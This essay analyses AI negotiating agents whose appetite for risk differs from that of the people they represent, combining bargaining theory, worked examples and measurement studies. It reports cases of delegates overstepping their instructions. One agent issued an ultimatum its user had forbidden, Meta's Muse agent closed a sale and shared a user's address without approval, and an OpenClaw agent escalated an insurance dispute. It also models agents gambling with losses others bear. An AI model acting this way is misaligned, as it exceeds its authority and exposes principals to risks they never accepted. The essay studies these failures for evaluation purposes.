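# Escalation by AI negotiators whose risk attitudes differ from those of the people they represent

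## How an AI negotiator can take risks its principal would refuse

An AI negotiator is a program, usually a large language model with some means of sending messages and closing deals, that bargains on behalf of someone else. The person, firm or state it acts for is the principal, who bears the results, and the program is the delegate. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week experiment at the AI company's San Francisco office, delegates bought and sold for the employees on both sides of a small marketplace. A larger use is procurement, where, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out, the delegate's offers, concessions and acceptances directly fix the contract terms. Automation also lets a firm bargain with suppliers that would be too expensive for people to negotiate with one by one, so a systematic error repeats across all of them.

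A delegate can fail its principal by giving too much away or by escalating. Escalation is a threat, demand or other move that makes breakdown more likely or more damaging. Breakdown is whatever happens if the parties reach no agreement, from a lost sale to a war.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report a small case in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. They ran 11,200 negotiations over seven games, including a bicycle sale and the hourly rate in a service contract, with eight language models as delegates. In one condition the delegate had only written instructions, and in the other it could consult a user, also played by a language model. One user described a preference as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and told the delegate not to "invent a stricter walk-away line". The delegate then told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable", an ultimatum the user had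 ruled out. The user could veto the final deal but could not see the messages between the two agents, and so had no chance to withdraw the ultimatum.

Pan and colleagues call this preference hardening. It occurred in 2.92 per cent of negotiations without a user and 17.35 per cent of those with one, and it was almost uncorrelated with the payout (median correlation 0.08). They do not count it as misbehaviour, since a hard position can be a legitimate tactic. They also did not measure how much risk the users or the delegates would accept, so the case shows that a delegate can issue an ultimatum against instructions, but not why it did.

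### Why a firm demand is a gamble

Every possible agreement in a bicycle sale exchanges a definite sum of money for a particular bicycle, so the agreement itself carries no risk. The risk comes from how a party tries to get the agreement it wants. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling begins with the bargaining range, the set of agreements that both sides prefer to breakdown. At any price within the range, at least one party would have accepted worse terms rather than lose the deal, and if both know the limits of the range, the other party knows this too. These facts therefore don't determine a price. To explain which price the parties reach, Schelling looks to tactics, above all commitment, a move that penalizes a party for backing down later or makes backing down impossible.

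His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer can claim that $16,000 is his limit, but the claim is false and the seller has no reason to believe it. So he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 is now his real limit. A seller who understands the bet and cannot get it cancelled must accept $16,000 or keep the house.

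Leaving the last choice to the seller gives the buyer an advantage, but it also means he can lose the house. The seller may refuse out of spite, or the buyer may have misjudged how far the seller can go. Both may also commit themselves at the same time. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where signing a letter binds its writer before the other person has read it. If they sign for incompatible prices, there is no sale, even if many prices would have suited both. A firm demand is therefore a gamble between a better agreement and breakdown, even though the agreement itself contains no uncertainty.

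Calling a term "non-negotiable" commits a negotiator only if backing down would harm the negotiator, for example by damaging a reputation for meaning what one says. But even without that commitment, a counterparty who believes the claim may walk away, so an empty ultimatum carries some of the risk of a real one.

Threats can also be hard to believe. In Schelling's account, the threatened act would typically hurt both sides, and the threatener would not want to carry it out once the threat had failed. One way to make such a threat credible is again commitment. The other is what he calls the threat that leaves something to chance, in which the threatener does not fully control whether the disaster happens. Someone in a rowing boat who starts rocking it is more convincing than someone who only says "row, or I'll tip us over and drown us both", because the rocking boat may tip over whether or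 not anybody decides that it should. Schelling had nuclear powers in mind, and argued that a limited war frightens an opponent partly through the damage it does and partly through the chance that it grows into a general war which neither side wants.

This tactic works only if it creates a real risk of disaster, and that risk accumulates the longer the opponent holds out. Schelling mentions a 1 per cent risk for each week, which comes to about 9.6 per cent over ten weeks. How much risk to accept depends partly on the odds and partly on one's taste for risk, which may differ between the delegate and the principal.

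### Dividing 100 under the threat of a fight

An agent's risk attitude is how it weighs a sure result against a gamble, apart from its beliefs about the odds. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a set of Rethink Priorities papers by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán on AI agents that act with little supervision, describes two such attitudes. A risk-averse agent prefers a high chance of a decent outcome to a lower chance of a better one, while a risk-seeking agent accepts a much higher risk of failure if the possible gain is large enough. People's risk attitudes vary a good deal and shape both what they do and what they approve of when others act for them.

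A simple example makes the idea exact. Two principals have 100 to divide. If they fail to agree they fight, the fight destroys 20, and each has an even chance of taking the whole of the remaining 80 and leaving the other with nothing. Each principal values an amount x at x to the power r, with r = 0.5, which is the square root of x. Under a square root each further unit adds less than the one before, and this is what makes the principals risk-averse. (With r = 1 only the average would matter.)

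For either principal, the fight has an expected utility of

½ × √80 + ½ × √0 ≈ 4.47.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that an agent values as much as the gamble. Here it is 20, the amount whose square root is 4.47. The fight yields 40 on average, but each principal would trade it for any guaranteed amount above 20.

Each principal accepts any share above 20, and so will let the other have anything up to 80. The bargaining range therefore runs from 20 to 80, a width of 60. Of that width, 20 is the amount the fight would destroy, and the other 40 comes from the principals' dislike of gambling, 20 from each.

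Now suppose that the other side has offered an even split, and the delegate is considering a binding demand for 70 instead. The demand lies inside the range, since it leaves the other side 30, but the other side may already have committed itself to something incompatible. Let p be the chance that it refuses and the fight follows. Accepting the offer gives the principal √50, or about 7.07. The demand gives

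(1 − p) × √70 + p × 4.47, where √70 ≈ 8.37.

The two are equal when p is about 0.33. The principal would want the delegate to demand 70 when the chance of refusal is below that, and to take the 50 when it is above. A faithful delegate, meaning one that makes the choices its principal would make with the same information, follows the same rule. A delegate with a higher r would still demand 70 at some odds its principal would not accept. The risk gap is the difference between their attitudes to risk.

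The result of one such gamble is poor evidence of whether the principal would have agreed to it. If the demand succeeds, the principal gets 70 instead of 50 and may well be delighted. Schelling compares this to Russian roulette, where surviving one turn doesn't show that the game is safe. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li mentions a reported incident in which an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw escalated a dispute with an insurance company, and the insurer reopened an investigation. Li adds that reconstructing exactly what the agent did, and why, was not straightforward. Without that reconstruction, nobody can tell what risk the agent took to get a result that sounds like a success for the user.

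### Other causes of the same behaviour

An observer who sees only the demand for 70 cannot tell whether the AI and its principal have different attitudes to risk, because at least four other causes can produce the same demand. These causes call for different remedies.

The delegate may misjudge the odds. If it has the principal's own r of 0.5 but puts the chance of refusal at 10 per cent when the true figure is 50, it will make the demand. Its principal, knowing the true figure, would not. Such a delegate may still be trying to do what its principal wants, which alignment researchers call intent alignment. It needs better estimates of what the other side will do, not a different attitude to risk.

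A delegate may also take risks its principal would refuse because it does not bear the losses. An AI never bears them in law, because, as Li notes, AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and responsibility for their acts falls on the people or companies behind them. This is harmless as long as the delegate's objective counts the principal's losses in full. Suppose instead that the objective credits the delegate with the agreed share after a deal but a flat 40 after any breakdown. A delegate with r = 0.5 will then demand 70 as long as the chance of refusal is below about 63 per cent, nearly twice its principal's limit, although the two have identical risk attitudes. Some principals may want such a delegate because it can make their threats believable. Schelling's list of ways to do this includes handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who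 has no responsibility for the further losses.

A liking for conflict is also different from a risk attitude. Schelling mentions threateners whose desire for revenge outweighs the damage to themselves. A delegate like this values beating or punishing the other side, apart from what its principal receives. It might turn down a sure 50 for a sure 20 if the other side also got only 20. No risk attitude explains that choice, because both outcomes are certain and more is better than less for any positive r.

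Finally, the delegate may have misread its instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the difference between a principal's instructions and the agent's interpretation of them while bargaining the "specification-execution gap". Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* reports a possible example, though not one of escalation. Matt J. Robb, a user, says Meta's agent Muse negotiated the sale of his keyboard, gave the buyer an address and arranged an evening pickup, and that the buyer came to the building at about 9:15pm. Robb says he had approved neither the deal nor the pickup. His screenshots don't make clear why Muse went ahead, but an agent can easily mistake permission to talk to a buyer for permission to close the deal.

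Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and has a separate duty to act only within its actual authority, so a bold move that serves the principal can still be a breach. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI delegates, applies this principle by giving the delegate a mandate with two thresholds that separate what it may accept alone from what it must ask about. In 30 per cent of the test's situations, the principal tightens the mandate partway through, so a delegate that read its instructions correctly at the start can still overstep them by the end.

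These causes can also occur together, and it is hard to tell which of them produced the ultimatum that Pan and colleagues recorded, because any of them could have led the delegate to use the word "non-negotiable". The delegate may have mistaken a target for a limit. It may have understood the instruction but bluffed, expecting the other side to give way first and ready to retreat if it didn't. Or it may have been willing to lose the deal.

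### Three possible verdicts

Some of these episodes end in unendorsed conflict, meaning conflict the principals would not have approved given the information available when the decision was made. There are three ways to describe what went wrong, and choosing between them requires tests that compare the delegate's conduct with that of a faithful delegate.

A conflict is an alignment failure if the delegate departed from what its principal wanted and a faithful delegate would have avoided the conflict. It is a bargaining failure if each delegate served its principal faithfully but the parties still missed an agreement that both preferred to breakdown. It is a joint failure if the conflict required both a delegate's departure from its principal's wishes and a particular strategic situation between the parties, so that no part of the result can be attributed to either cause alone.

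## Comparing the principal's willingness to take risks with the AI's

An evaluator first measures the principal's risk attitude, from choices between gambles or from a record of earlier decisions, then gives the AI the same choices and compares the results. The evaluator then repeats the comparison with choices like those in the negotiation, because a risk attitude measured in one setting often doesn't carry over to another.

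### What the principal would accept

The principal's own attitude is not always the right standard. Rethink Priorities describes two relationships between a user and an AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user, and its developers fit it to that user's risk attitude. The developers of an off-the-shelf tool fix its risk attitude in advance, and users pick a version from a menu, much as savers pick a pension fund. The model for such a menu is a table from the broker Charles Schwab, which shows that between 1970 and 2014 a conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1 per cent a year with a maximum loss of 14.0 per cent, and an aggressive one 10.0 per cent a year with a maximum loss of 44.4 per cent. Savers can choose between them without having to describe their attitude to risk.

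Which of these suits an AI depends partly on whether people care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a cautious client learns that a financial adviser bet the client's retirement savings on a long shot, which happened to pay off. The bet still did some harm if the client minds having the money gambled, but not if the client's caution is only a means of getting money. Rethink Priorities finds it most plausible that an AI should defer to its user's risk attitude when it acts as the user's representative, since other people take its conduct as the user's own. Most AI negotiators act in this role. But a company that buys a procurement agent with "firm" and "flexible" settings is choosing between preset risk profiles, so the agent should be compared with the profile the company chose.

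Economists often measure a person's risk attitude with a price list. In a well-known version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, each of ten rows offers a choice between a safe gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises by 10 percentage points a row, from 10 per cent in the first to 100 per cent in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the safe gamble in the first four rows and the risky one from then on, while a risk-averse person would switch later. In Holt and Laury's studies, 56 to 81 per cent of people were risk-averse, 13 to 29 per cent were neutral and 6 to 15 per cent were risk-seeking.

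The row at which someone switches gives a rough value for r, the exponent that set the risk attitude of the two principals in the example of dividing 100. The table shows how the row and r correspond for four values of r. It also gives the certainty equivalent of the fight in that example, and the chance of refusal above which a negotiator already offered 50 should stop demanding 70.

| r | Safe choices out of ten | Certainty equivalent of the fight | Highest acceptable chance of refusal |
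|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 34 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 20 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 8 | 20% |

A principal with an r of 0.5 and a delegate with an r of 0.8 differ by only one row of the price list, so one careless answer could hide the difference or create a false one. In the negotiation, though, the difference is large. When the chance of a fight is 50%, the delegate would still demand 70, while its principal would have settled for 50 at a much lower risk of one.

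Rethink Priorities advises against relying on lists of hypothetical gambles to measure risk attitudes. People chose more cautiously when Holt and Laury paid out the winnings than when the money was hypothetical. They also became more cautious as the stakes rose, but only when the money was real. Different methods of asking also rank the same people differently from most to least cautious. Rethink Priorities puts more trust in what people have done and in their answers to general questions about themselves. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, people's answers about how willing they were to take risks predicted their behaviour in experiments with real payoffs, as did their smoking habits and traffic offences.

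Even a good general measure of willingness to take risks can be inaccurate for a particular kind of decision. In the German survey, people's attitudes to risk in driving, money, health, leisure and careers correlated at only about 0.5, so a person who is cautious with savings may be bold in a dispute with a landlord. The best evidence for an AI negotiator to use would probably be the principal's past negotiations, including offers the principal turned down.

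A principal without such a record can describe their attitude to risk in words or make some test choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two methods. In the study, 267 people in the United States chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose on their behalf. They could look back at their choices as they wrote. They then made 13 more choices. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these from the subject's earlier choices, and another tried to predict them from the prompt. Each subject's bonus came from one lottery drawn at random, which could be one that an AI had picked, so subjects had a reason to choose honestly and write a useful prompt.

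The AI given the subject's earlier choices matched 74 per cent of the later ones, the AI given the prompt matched 71 per cent, and an AI given neither matched 65 per cent. Two earlier choices from the harder questions were enough to equal the prompt's result, but with two from easy questions the AI matched only 68 per cent.

Most of the prompt's disadvantage came from how the subjects wrote it. When Claude wrote the prompts from the same 13 choices, the match rate rose to 73 per cent. Its prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' prompts. People were also not reliably better than chance at choosing the method that served them better. Excluding ties, 56 per cent handed their decisions to the more accurate AI.

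Ellis and Huang's result can be reconciled with the low rank that Rethink Priorities gives to lottery choices, because their lotteries paid real money and they used lotteries to predict other lotteries, where the transfer is easiest. Even there, the AI mispredicted about a quarter of the choices. It was right on 99 per cent of easy questions and 69 per cent of hard ones, and the decision to risk a breakdown is more like the hard ones. The people themselves probably account for some of the errors, because a standard economic model fitted to the same choices did no better (75 per cent), and both methods were less accurate for people who broke the rules of expected utility more often.

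A match rate also doesn't show the direction of the AI's errors. An AI that fails to match a quarter of its principal's choices may be too bold, too cautious or erratic, and these faults have very different consequences in a negotiation. Testers should therefore record how often the AI gambled when the principal did not, and how often it declined a gamble the principal took.

Unequal skill at writing instructions also affects the results of bargaining. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for buying and selling agents in an experimental marketplace, and compared the agents' deals with those that people negotiated themselves. The agents' deals varied at least as much as the people's. Who had written the instructions mattered as much as the information or code that the agents shared, and often more. The writer's gender and personality helped to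 predict the outcome, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people, although the agents had no access to either. Imas and colleagues call the ability to make an agent pursue one's own aims "machine fluency", and found that it varied considerably between people. Two principals who are equally willing to take risks may therefore end up with agents that take very different risks.

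### Fitting a curve to the AI's choices

The same logic works for the delegate: one records its choices and looks for a utility curve that would explain them. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, generated random pairs of lotteries and recorded which one each model picked. They assumed that the model gives each lottery an expected utility U, and that the riskier lottery becomes a likelier choice the more its U exceeds that of the safer one:

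P(risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(risky) − U(safe)))).

The number β measures how closely the model's choices follow its valuations. When β is zero, the model picks between the two lotteries at random, and when β is high, it nearly always picks the one it values more. A statistical procedure finds the curve and the β that best fit the recorded choices.

In the earlier example, the fight offers an even chance of 80 or nothing, and here the alternative is a sure 30. With r = 0.5, the fight has a utility of 4.47 and the sure amount 5.48, so if β is 2 the model should choose the fight about 12 per cent of the time. With r = 0.8, the utilities are 16.65 and 15.20, and the model should choose the fight about 95 per cent of the time. A model that usually chose the fight would therefore raise the estimate of r.

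The curve is meaningful only if it also predicts choices that weren't used to fit it. Wang and colleagues tried a wide range of curves on six small models. The best one predicted 94 per cent of choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 60 per cent for a small DeepSeek model trained to reason step by step. Guessing would get about half right, so an r for the DeepSeek model would be close to meaningless. All six models also came out as "average" on a 13-question test that financial planners use to assess clients, even though their lottery choices fitted curves of quite different shapes.

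If a test does find a gap, there are several ways to try to close it. Telling a model to be aggressive or cautious worked in a crude way. It moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.7 on the planners' test to 44.6 or 15.9. Hitting a particular target was harder. Wang and colleagues put up to 40 sample choices in the prompt and saw no improvement. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, did work. With the better of two methods, the models matched 85 to 98 per cent of the choices that the target curve would generate. (The same kind of training could make an AI deliberately cautious, as a safeguard.)

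This training used lotteries over money, and it mostly changed attitudes to financial risk. On a questionnaire that also covered health, ethics, recreation and social life, answers outside finance changed much less. A firm that fine-tunes its delegate on lotteries might therefore correct the delegate's risk-taking over price without much changing how readily it threatens a lawsuit.

These results appear to conflict with Ellis and Huang's, whose AI learned something useful from two choices, while Wang and colleagues' models learned nothing from 40. The most likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, while Ellis and Huang used Claude Opus 4.5, which was far larger and reasoned at length before answering. The tasks also differed, since Ellis and Huang's AI was imitating a person and the smaller models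 were imitating a formula. Ellis and Huang's result is probably the better guide for a principal using a current model.

### How the models compare with people

In a lottery the odds are given, but a negotiator has to estimate them, so a bold demand may come from optimism about the other side rather than willingness to take risks. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate perceived danger from risk attitude. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through a hidden wind, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and dividing money among investments. In each task the participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers graded on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. They then fitted a curve relating ratings to decisions and used its average height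 to measure risk attitude, because it describes how boldly a participant acts at a given level of perceived danger.

The people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models clustered near the human average. This suggests that an unadjusted delegate will suit a typical principal fairly well but will be too bold for the most cautious principals and too timid for the boldest.

Sun and colleagues report that five of the six models kept the same order, from most to least cautious, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest of all the models with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. With Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task correlated only weakly with the order in the other two (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). A principal cannot know in advance whether a new model will be another exception, so testing it in one area is not enough.

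The method also depends on a rating of 70 meaning the same thing for every rater. If a model gives a rating of 70 where a person would give 50, the model will look bolder even if the two behave identically.

Other evidence suggests that an AI can be more cautious than people. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports on a game played by copies of the model Llama-3.3-70B. Players looked for food at one of nine places, and places further out offered larger rewards but more danger from a predator. Wenning Deng, Ketika Garg and Dean Mobbs had earlier given the same game to 764 people, who went to place 4.94 on average. The copies of the model stayed closer in, at 4.26 on average, and the spread of their risk preferences was only about half that among people.

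A delegate that is more cautious than its principal may give away things the principal would have fought for, though it is unlikely to start a conflict the principal would oppose. In the example of dividing 100, a delegate with an r of 0.3 would accept a share of 10 to avoid the fight, although its principal would rather fight than take less than 20.

Okada and colleagues also found that the average was 3.11 when a short persona in the prompt described the agent as cautious and 7.18 when it described the agent as daring. This difference is far larger than the one between the model without a persona and people. Telling an AI delegate to be a tough negotiator could therefore matter more than the choice of model, though the experiment did not involve negotiating against an opponent.

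The way a situation is described can have a similar effect. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on people, we take more risks when we face a loss than when we stand to gain. Payne (2025) tested this on five language models in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*. Each scenario offered three options with the same average payoff: 0.5 for certain, an even chance of 1, or a one-in-four chance of 2. Each scenario had two versions, one about winning something and the other about preventing a loss.

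In a maritime crisis, the models took the middle option, "match", in 75 per cent of decisions when they faced a loss and 45 per cent when they stood to gain. In a border dispute the figures were 75 and 33 per cent. Across the three crises that Payne wrote in English, the models chose the riskiest option, "escalate", only once in over 700 decisions. In a French version of the border dispute they chose it 12 times, in 6.4 per cent of decisions under loss and 3.3 per cent under gain, so the language made some difference.

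Outside geopolitics the pattern was inconsistent. In the role of a coach, the models chose the most reckless play 86 per cent of the time when their team was losing and less than 1 per cent of the time when the score was level. In a scenario about changing careers, the effect reversed, and the models were more cautious when facing a loss. In a business merger, no model ever chose "demand", the riskiest option. When Payne removed the story and left only the mathematics, the two models he tested that way always rated the options as equally good.

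No single value of r can explain these results. Since the averages are equal, any r below 1 favours the certain option and any r above 1 favours the long shot, so the middle option is never the best of the three. Yet the models usually chose the middle option, "match", when they faced a loss in the two military crises. They must have been responding to something besides the payoffs, and in one explanation OpenAI's model o3 defended "match" as proportional and legally defensible. Their refusal to escalate may likewise have been a reaction to the word and its associations. If so, it might not extend to the same act under a milder name, such as "holding firm". Each choice was also a single decision with no opponent to respond, unlike those in a 2026 tournament of simulated nuclear crises.

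Payne's findings are compatible with Sun and colleagues' stable ranking. If a change of wording makes every model more willing to take risks, the models can keep the same order while each model's gap from its principal changes. This could easily happen in a negotiation, where a delegate with a target price may treat any lower offer as a loss and become more willing to gamble, even if it was cautious on a test that involved only gains.

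### When the delegate can be cut off and the principal cannot

A delegate's working conditions may also make it bolder or more timid without changing its utility curve. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a survival bandit, a mathematical model of an agent that repeatedly chooses among uncertain options and must stop permanently if its budget runs out. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can in a fixed number of rounds and has no built-in preference for or against risk.

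Their example is an assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. It has three options:

- asking the user for more detail, which is certain to add 1
- a moderate answer, with a 90 per cent chance of adding 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, for an average of 7
- a very detailed answer, with a 95 per cent chance of adding 10 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, for an average of 4.5.

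The moderate answer is best on average. But suppose one round remains and the assistant's budget is 10. The assistant can lose no more than 10, so to it the moderate answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the detailed answer is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. It now prefers the detailed answer, which could lose 100, because only 10 of that loss would come out of its own budget. If the user or the company has to bear the other 90, the assistant is risking their money.

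The same small budget has the opposite effect when many rounds remain. The assistant would lose all its future rewards if it were cut off, so it asks safe questions until it has built up a reserve. With a large enough budget, it returns to the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that an agent close to being cut off gambles if the end is near and plays safe if it is far away, and that an agent with ample resources chooses by average reward.

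Increasing the penalty for the disaster does nothing here, because the assistant already ignores any loss beyond its remaining 10 and so treats a loss of 1,000 the same as a loss of 100. Increasing the reward for an option that cannot lead to the disaster, such as asking for more detail, can work. If no such option exists, changing the rewards may not help at all.

A negotiating delegate could meet both conditions. If it scores nothing after a breakdown and has one message left before a deadline, it has little reason to care how bad the breakdown would be for its principal. A delegate that expects to negotiate hundreds more deals, but will be replaced after one failure, may concede too much to keep going. These results are about perfect planners who know the odds, and a language model will behave this way only to the extent that it has learned to plan around its own cut-off. If it has, a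 lottery test without a deadline will not detect the problem.

### Making the test resemble the negotiation

People who act for others do not match their principals' risk attitudes either. *Are You Risk Averse Over Other People's Money?* (Chakravarty, Harrison and colleagues, 2005) reports laboratory experiments in which people were less risk-averse when deciding for an anonymous stranger than when deciding for themselves. They were also less risk-averse than they believed the stranger to be, so they had not simply misjudged what the stranger wanted. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose view Rethink Priorities discusses, recommends roughly the reverse, that someone deciding for a person whose risk attitude is unknown should be as cautious as is reasonable.

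So an AI delegate that is bolder than its principal may be no bolder than the human agent the principal would otherwise have hired. This matters to a firm choosing between the two, though it doesn't make the delegate faithful to the principal's own attitude to risk. Acting for an anonymous stranger is also an extreme case, and a lawyer who knows the client and hopes to keep their business may well behave differently.

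A lottery test may not predict how a delegate bargains, for several reasons. One is that every such test on a language model is hypothetical, because the model neither receives the winnings nor suffers the losses. Rethink Priorities distrusts this kind of evidence about people mainly because the stakes are hypothetical. This objection may not apply to a model, for which a real negotiation may be no different from an imaginary one, but we still can't assume that its choices in lotteries will carry over to negotiations.

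Models can also give cautious answers without having a cautious attitude. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tail. The average prize is infinite, yet people offer only small sums, and so did nearly all the models. At one of the two settings tested, the median bid was $10. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which removes the largest prizes and can only make the game less valuable. At the same setting, 26 of the 28 models now bid $21, the average prize in the shorter game.

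Many of the models therefore offered more for the worse game. Their low bids in the original version probably reflect what people usually say about a famous puzzle. When the game had an exact average, the models calculated it and bid that amount. Someone who had seen only the low bids would have expected the models to negotiate cautiously.

Another party's presence can also change how much risk an agent takes. When Okada and colleagues paired their agents and averaged the two choices, each agent moved towards its partner's level of risk. People do this too, but among people the bolder partner shifts more, whereas among the agents the more cautious one did. The partners in that game shared rewards and losses equally, so the finding may not hold between opponents. If it did, a delegate that seemed safe on its own would become bolder against an aggressive counterparty, which is when its principal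 most needs it to stay calm.

A more useful test would use the actual decision. The tester could offer the delegate a choice between a sure 50 and demanding 70, state the chance of refusal, and raise it in steps until the delegate takes the 50. The principal answers the same questions. Both then repeat them with the 50 described first as a gain over breakdown and then as a shortfall from a target, and the delegate repeats them once more with a deadline about to expire. The tester then stops stating the odds and has the delegate play against an opponent, writing down its estimate of the chance of refusal before each move, as the participants did in the study by Sun and colleagues. If the principal takes the 50 once the chance of refusal passes 33 per cent, a delegate that demands 70 after writing down 10 per cent may only be too optimistic about the other side. Optimism cannot explain the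 same demand if the delegate wrote down 50 per cent.

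## Working out what the difference does to the bargaining

A tester who has values of r for both the principal and the delegate can calculate how the gap between them affects a negotiation, at least in a simple case. In the example of dividing 100, both principals have an r of 0.5. If talks break down, the two sides fight, and each has an even chance of getting 80 or nothing.

### How much room the delegates leave

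For an agent with exponent r, the fight has an expected utility of ½ × 80^r. Setting this equal to c^r gives the certainty equivalent c:

c = 80 × (½)^(1/r).

The certainty equivalent is 20 when r is 0.5, 40 when r is 1, 56.6 when r is 2 and 67.3 when r is 4. A delegate turns down any share below its certainty equivalent, so the width of the bargaining range is 100 minus the sum of the two delegates' certainty equivalents. If that sum is more than 100, there is no range.

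| r of A's delegate | r of B's delegate | Least A's delegate accepts | Least B's delegate accepts | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 20 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 67.3 | 20 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 56.6 | 56.6 | none (13.1 short) |
| 4 | 1 | 67.3 | 40 | none (7.3 short) |

If A sends a delegate with an r of 2 and B sends a faithful one, the two can still agree, but not on an even split. A's delegate would rather fight than take 50, although A would have settled for anything above 20. If B also sends a delegate with an r of 2, no division satisfies both delegates, and they fight over a sum that their principals could have divided in any proportion from 20–80 to 80–20. Two delegates with the same r will fight if it exceeds about 1.47.

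A single delegate cannot close the range against a faithful delegate of B's, however high its r, because its certainty equivalent stays below 80 and B's delegate will settle for 20. This holds only because B is cautious. If both principals are risk-neutral (r = 1), a faithful delegate for B needs 40, so a delegate with an r of 4 closes the range alone, as would any with an r above about 2.4. Judging how dangerous a delegate is therefore requires knowing who will be on the other side.

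In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) shows that two states that are risk-averse or risk-neutral always have some division they both prefer to a costly fight, provided they can divide the stakes finely enough and agree on the odds. In his example, two parties have $100 to divide and can instead fight for the whole sum at even odds, which costs each of them $20. The fight is then worth $30 to each on average, so risk-neutral parties prefer any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. Risk aversion widens this range, and some range would remain even if fighting cost nothing.

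The rule doesn't cover risk-seeking parties. Fearon doubts that many leaders are risk-seeking, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. He compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler who accepts one bet after another until the state and the regime are gone. This argument is reasonable for people who want to stay in power, but it doesn't rule out a risk-seeking program, because a program's r depends on its training and prompt.

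A mild taste for risk does not always remove the bargaining range. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a Florida State University lecture, uses the same kind of utility curve for two nations with 40 and 60 per cent chances of winning. Some agreements are still acceptable to both nations when each has an exponent of 1.5, but none are when each has an exponent of 2. In the example of dividing 100, two delegates with exponents of 1.5 are already just past the limit at which the range disappears. The limit differs because the range also depends on how much the fight would destroy, and a more destructive fight can preserve a range even for delegates with a stronger taste for risk.

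These figures cover only fixed divisions of the money. Suppose the two delegates with an r of 2 could also agree to toss a coin for the whole 100. Each would value the toss at 70.7 and the fight at only 56.6, so both would accept. Whenever a fight would destroy something, a lottery with the same odds gives both sides the gamble they like without the damage. Fearon mentions Mafia dons who apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid a war between families. However, few principals would authorise an AI to settle a contract this way. Those in the example, with an r of 0.5, would value the coin toss the same as a sure 25, which is slightly better than the fight but half as good as an even split.

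### What boldness can win

A bold delegate may also get better terms. The usual way to calculate the terms is a formula that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains in utility compared with breakdown.

Nash derived the formula from four conditions on a reasonable settlement, not from a description of how people make offers and counteroffers. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) reviews these conditions. No other agreement should be better for both sides, and parties in identical positions should do equally well. Removing agreements that nobody would have chosen should not change the result, and neither should measuring utility on a different scale.

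With two faithful delegates the positions are identical, so each side gets 50. Now let A replace its delegate with a risk-neutral one. If A's share is x, that delegate gains x − 40 over breakdown, while B's faithful delegate gains √(100 − x) − 4.47. The product is

(x − 40) × (√(100 − x) − 4.47).

At an even split, the product is 10 × 2.60, or 26.0. If A gets 70, it is 30 × 1.01, or about 30.2. The product peaks between these two splits, at 37.3, when A gets about 61.5 and B gets about 38.5.

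The split shifts because moving one unit changes the two delegates' gains over breakdown by different percentages. At an even split, one more unit for A raises the gain of A's risk-neutral delegate by 10 per cent and lowers the gain of B's delegate by 2.7 per cent, so the product of their gains increases. As A's share grows, each further unit raises the first gain by a smaller percentage and lowers the second by a larger one, until both percentages are about 4.7 when A has 61.5 units. If A's delegate had been faithful, both percentages would have been 2.7 at the even split, and the split would have stayed even.

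A's principal receives 61.5 instead of 50 without a fight, and may well be glad of the mismatch. Some principals might therefore choose a bold delegate on purpose. A timid delegate reduces the principal's share. If r is 0.3 for A's delegate and 0.5 for B's, A's share falls to about 40.

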